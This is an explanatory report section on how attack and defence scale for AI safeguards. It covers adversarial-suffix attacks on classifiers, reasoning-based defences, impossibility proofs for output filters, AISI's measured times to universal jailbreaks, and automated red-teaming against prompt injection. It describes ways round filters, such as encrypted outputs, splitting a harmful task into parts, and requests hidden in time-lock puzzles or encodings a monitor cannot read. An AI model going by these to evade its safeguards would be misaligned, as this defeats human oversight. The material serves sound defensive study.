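The cyberattack model also assumes that no new flaws appear. If they do, attackers and defenders race to find each one, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model, and doubling both sides' search rates doesn't change the odds of who finds it first. The number of flaws that attackers find first then depends on how quickly new ones appear. Each ability an AI model gains, such as reading another cipher, can create new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect software defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most of the flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

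### Doubling compute on both sides

Howe and colleagues measured how attack and defence scale with compute. They used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and mostly turned them into classifiers that give one of two labels, which makes it clear whether an attack worked. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

The six classification tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, compare two passwords, and compare the lengths of two words. An attack succeeded if it changed a label the model had previously got right. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

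All three attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The weakest, RandomToken, tried one random string after another. BEAST built a string one token at a time and kept the most promising candidates. The strongest, GCG, used the model's gradients to decide which tokens to change, so it needs access to the model's weights.

Larger size alone did not reliably protect models. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, one Pythia model was easier to fool than a model less than a fiftieth of its size. Larger chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' earlier safety training.

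They then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. They also strengthened the attack from round to round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more compute in total.

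The protection extended to some new attacks but not to others.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG with twice as many steps | Protection held at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Protection held at every size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Success fell from over 95% to under 75% on small models, with less benefit for large ones |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
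| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No size was reliably protected |

The last two rows matter most for jailbreaks. Only the attack's position changed, yet the protection weakened and then failed, and a jailbreaker can change much more than the position of a string.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size, s was below 1, meaning that when the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker could keep the 2% success rate with a less than twofold increase in its own compute. The defender did even worse against attacks that the training had not included.

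Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defensive training. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. No model in the study had reached that point, so the claim is an extrapolation.

Under the same formula, the extrapolation requires the defender to keep building larger models to stay ahead, because growth in model size raises k but s stays below 1. Suppose s is 0.5 and a model has grown large enough for attack and defence to need the same compute. If the defender then doubles the training on that model, the compute needed for an attack rises by only 41%, and defence again needs more compute than attack. Larger models are also more capable and therefore more attractive to attackers.

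Part of the advantage of large models, when measured in attack compute, may not carry over to hosted services. Larger models use more compute per query, so attacking them takes more compute even if it takes no more steps. Before adversarial training, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps to break. An attacker using a hosted service pays the advertised price per query, however much compute the provider uses.

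Other features of the study may have made the defender look weaker. It compares the compute for attacking a single input with the compute for the whole training run, although one training run protects every input. The training also used GCG, which needs a lot of compute to find examples, and Howe and colleagues suggest that more efficient methods could change s in the defender's favour. The study did not test filters around the model, and its comparisons of attack and defence compute used classifiers. It is therefore good evidence about one method of defence, but it cannot be used to determine s for a finished product.

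### More reasoning for each request

A defender can also use extra compute when a request arrives. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them on the attacks. As reasoning increased, many attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions. For example, extra reasoning helps little when the rules leave it unclear whether a request is allowed.

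*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Harmful material has more chances to appear in a longer chain of reasoning, so attackers may have already read it by the time the model refuses.

Unlike training, this defence adds a cost to every request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, spending an extra cent on reasoning for each request costs the provider $100 per attack. The provider could lower this to $5.50 by limiting the extra reasoning to the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic, the share that Anthropic's probe passed to a more expensive filter. This works only if the first check catches nearly every attack.

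### What the impossibility proofs rule out

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that certain defences can never be complete, whatever resources go into them. It examines filters that try to judge the meaning of a model's output. Such a filter would have to judge programs too, because models can write them. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether running it will produce a particular kind of behaviour.

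Encryption raises a more practical problem. Suppose the model encrypts its answer with a key the attacker knows. With a perfect cipher, an encrypted weapon recipe has the same statistical properties as an encrypted cake recipe of the same length, so a filter that sees only the encrypted text can do no better than guess which one it is.

These arguments show that an output filter cannot classify every text correctly, but they don't rule out a filter whose only errors are blocking harmless text. A developer can block anything the filter cannot read, though this also blocks some legitimate uses. Anthropic's rule against teaching its model any cipher applies this approach to inputs, where the cipher's instructions are visible to the filter. The attack also requires the model to encrypt a long answer accurately, which stronger models will probably do better.

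Glukhov and colleagues' other main argument is that an attacker can split some harmful tasks into harmless parts. If each part has legitimate uses, a filter that judges one answer at a time has to allow all of them or block many honest users.

An attacker who splits a task into separate questions must know how to divide it and combine the answers, so this attack is less useful to novices, who need the most help. A provider can also check an account's whole history, though an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or models. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, where a system limits what each user can do instead of relying on recognising every harmful message.

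In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter weaker than the model it guards cannot always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They use time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation that more machines cannot speed up. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computation to solve but the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a puzzle containing a harmless request.

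The proof shows that for some models, no such filter works. It does not show that current commercial models would solve the puzzles and follow the instructions hidden in them, or that a real attack would take few resources. The proof does not cover a filter with as much computation as the model, but such a filter may double the computation needed for every request. Blocking all such puzzles would also work, and few honest users would notice.

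Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe using only filters that have no access to its internals. Probes partly address this problem because they read the model's internal activity after the model has decoded the request. The proof is therefore a reason to prefer probes to small external filters, though attackers can sometimes mislead probes too.

### How long experts take to break hosted models

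The proofs don't establish how much effort a break takes, so the size of the remaining gap has to be measured. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

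The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This roughly 40-fold increase in time is the clearest sign that developers can make their systems harder to break.

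Progress varied by type of harmful content and by developer. In a talk that same month, Davies of AISI said that biological misuse took about five hours to unlock on one system, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. For the latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours depending on the developer.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the improvements mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards. It also notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that its monitor can't. This is a practical version of the weakness described in Ball and colleagues' proof.

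AISI's list of publications, which runs to late October 2026, contains no second trends report, so the 2026 evidence comes from tests of individual models. According to The Decoder, the universal jailbreak that AISI found for GPT-5.5 in six hours worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

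AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

| System | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
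|---|---|---|
| First system in AISI's comparison | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cybersecurity | Some within hours, in every round |

These figures do not form a single trend. Cybersecurity is harder to defend than biology because so much legitimate work resembles an attack, so six hours in 2026 may represent better safeguards than seven hours did in 2025. But the figures are not evidence that a 40-fold increase every six months has become normal. Some of the first increase was probably easy to achieve because the weaker system had not blocked a public jailbreak.

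AISI also does not report how much was spent on safeguards for the two systems it compared, which may not have come from the same company. If A rose 40-fold between them, s was above 1 only if that spending rose less than 40-fold.

A developer could estimate s for its own products by giving equally skilled testers the same set of requests for each new version and recording the median time to a universal jailbreak. It would also have to record its spending on safeguards, including the cost of extra computation and wrongly blocked requests. It would need new testers each time, because returning testers would get faster with practice and make the defence seem to scale worse than it does.

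### When both sides use AI

Expert time is a useful measure only while people do most of the searching. If an AI system could do seven hours of expert work for the price of 10 minutes of an expert's time, the 40-fold increase would disappear. In the earlier formula for expected cost, c/p, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt cancels a tenfold fall in its chance of success.

Automated attacks on strong defences already exist, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI announced in February 2026.

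Defenders can use the same kind of automation. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against a group of defending models. Training rewarded the attacker for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. OpenAI used about as much compute for this as for some of its largest post-training runs.

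Most of the published results concern prompt injection. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The company found no loss of general ability or increase in wrongful refusals.

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra and reports that resistance to indirect injections, which arrive in material such as web pages, rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79%, which is an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 18 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

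These results show that a defender can learn to resist a known attacker, but a real attacker can train a new model against the new defence. OpenAI found that training its attackers further kept revealing new ways to break existing models. Tests against attackers that were not used to train the defender give better evidence. OpenAI tested Astra on harmful requests with such attackers, which could adapt over several turns. It counted a defence as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although the attackers were still OpenAI's own.

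Automated search has not yet found everything that human experts can find. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, yet AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round before release. The resources used in the two efforts can't be compared directly, because OpenAI was trying to find as many weaknesses as possible, while AISI needed only one. Automation has not removed this difference, which is the defender's coverage problem.

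Garfinkel and Dafoe identify one way automation could help the defender. Similar tools may find similar flaws, so a defender who runs them first can repair much of what an attacker would later find. Suppose a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100. If they search independently, the defender will on average have repaired only one of the attacker's 100. If 80 of the flaws they find are the same, the attacker still has 20 working attacks, so similar tools help most when the defender also searches far more thoroughly.

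Defenders have other advantages that attackers cannot easily copy. A developer can search for attacks before release, read the model's private reasoning and internal activity, and keep its best attacking model to itself, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. But attackers can wait for better AI and then use it against any system whose defences have not kept up.

Open-weight models also limit how long these defences matter for a given ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Once an open model has the ability, an attacker doesn't need to get past a closed model's safeguards. AISI still considers strong safeguards worthwhile because the delay gives defenders time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software before the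 skills become available to everyone.
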